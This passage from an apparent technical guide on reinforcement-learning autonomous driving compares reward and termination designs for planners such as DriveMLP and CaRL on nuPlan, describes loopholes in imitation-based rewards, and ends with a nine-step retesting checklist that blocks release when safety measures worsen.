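The agent trains among recorded vehicles that don't react to it, so their movements become unrealistic once the agent behaves very differently from the human. An episode therefore ends with a penalty of 1 if the car collides, leaves the road or drives at more than twice the human's speed. Since every other reward is positive, the agent also loses the rewards it would have received by continuing. The speed rule doesn't apply to a car that stops while the human drives on, but that car soon receives almost no reward.

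On nuPlan with reacting traffic, DriveMLP scored 86.5 with these rules in place. The score fell to 78.7 without the off-road rule, 79.1 without the collision rule, and 84.1 without the speed rule. Rewarding the agent for driving like a good driver was not enough to teach it to avoid the worst outcomes.

DriveMLP beat the other imitation-based planners in its comparison when traffic reacted, but the comparison leaves out planners with rule-based rewards, such as CaRL, which scored 90.6 on the same test. CaRL also scored higher on avoiding at-fault collisions, 97.1 out of 100 against DriveMLP's 94.5. DriveMLP's score stayed between 82 and 87 as its mini-batch size changed from 128 to 2,048. Large mini-batches therefore don't ruin every reward that includes closeness to a target, though the two experiments used different simulators and inputs.

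Rewarding an agent for matching a human driver creates its own loopholes. If the recorded driver cut a corner, the agent earns the most by cutting it too, unless that ends the episode. The agent also loses reward if it waits longer at a junction than the driver did, even when waiting is safer. In failures shown by Canevaro and colleagues, the trained car overshot a turn into the opposite lane, braked late for an obstacle or hit another vehicle from the side. The late braking may be partly due to a short planning horizon, since a reward six seconds ahead counted for only 12% of its value. But a slightly longer horizon lowered the overall score.

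For an agent trained in this way, a small distance from the human's path shows mainly that training worked.

### Retesting before release

A repaired agent needs the full set of checks again, because a repair can introduce a fault that an earlier version did not have. Testers should set the limits, including an acceptable crash rate, before looking at the results, and should test on drives that were not used for tuning.

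1. Recalculate the cheapest exit with the new reward, discount factor and time limit. Block release if crashing, leaving the road or delaying arrival pays better than finishing in any situation the car is likely to meet.
2. Run both EarlyTerm tests on the training code. Block release if it fails either one, and retrain after fixing it.
3. Compare a crash halfway with a parked car, and work out the indifference point. CaRL's reward would fail here, so a failure need not block release by itself. It does rule out using return as evidence of safety.
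4. Repeat the corner calculation for the sharpest bends. If the best-paid line runs close to the edge, measure edge clearance there, and block release if any part of the car crosses the limit.
5. Retrain with several random seeds and plot reward against safety at each checkpoint. Block any checkpoint at or after the point where reward improves and safety gets worse.
6. Count how the runs ended. Block release if the completion rate has fallen below the limit, however low the cross-track error, or if any early ending has no known cause.
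7. Measure collisions per kilometre, speed at impact, edge clearance and two-dimensional time to collision. Block release if any of them breaks its limit. **A worse result on a safety measure that stayed out of the reward should block release even if everything else has improved.**
8. Reduce the tyre grip and delay the agent's reactions, as Fuchs and colleagues did. Block release if a change that the car could plausibly meet in use makes it hit something or leave the road.
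9. Rerun the blind probes on the benchmark. If a probe scores about as well as the agent, disregard the benchmark score and block release until other evidence supports the claim it was meant to prove.

After any further change to the reward, the termination rules, the agent's inputs or the training code, start again from the first step.
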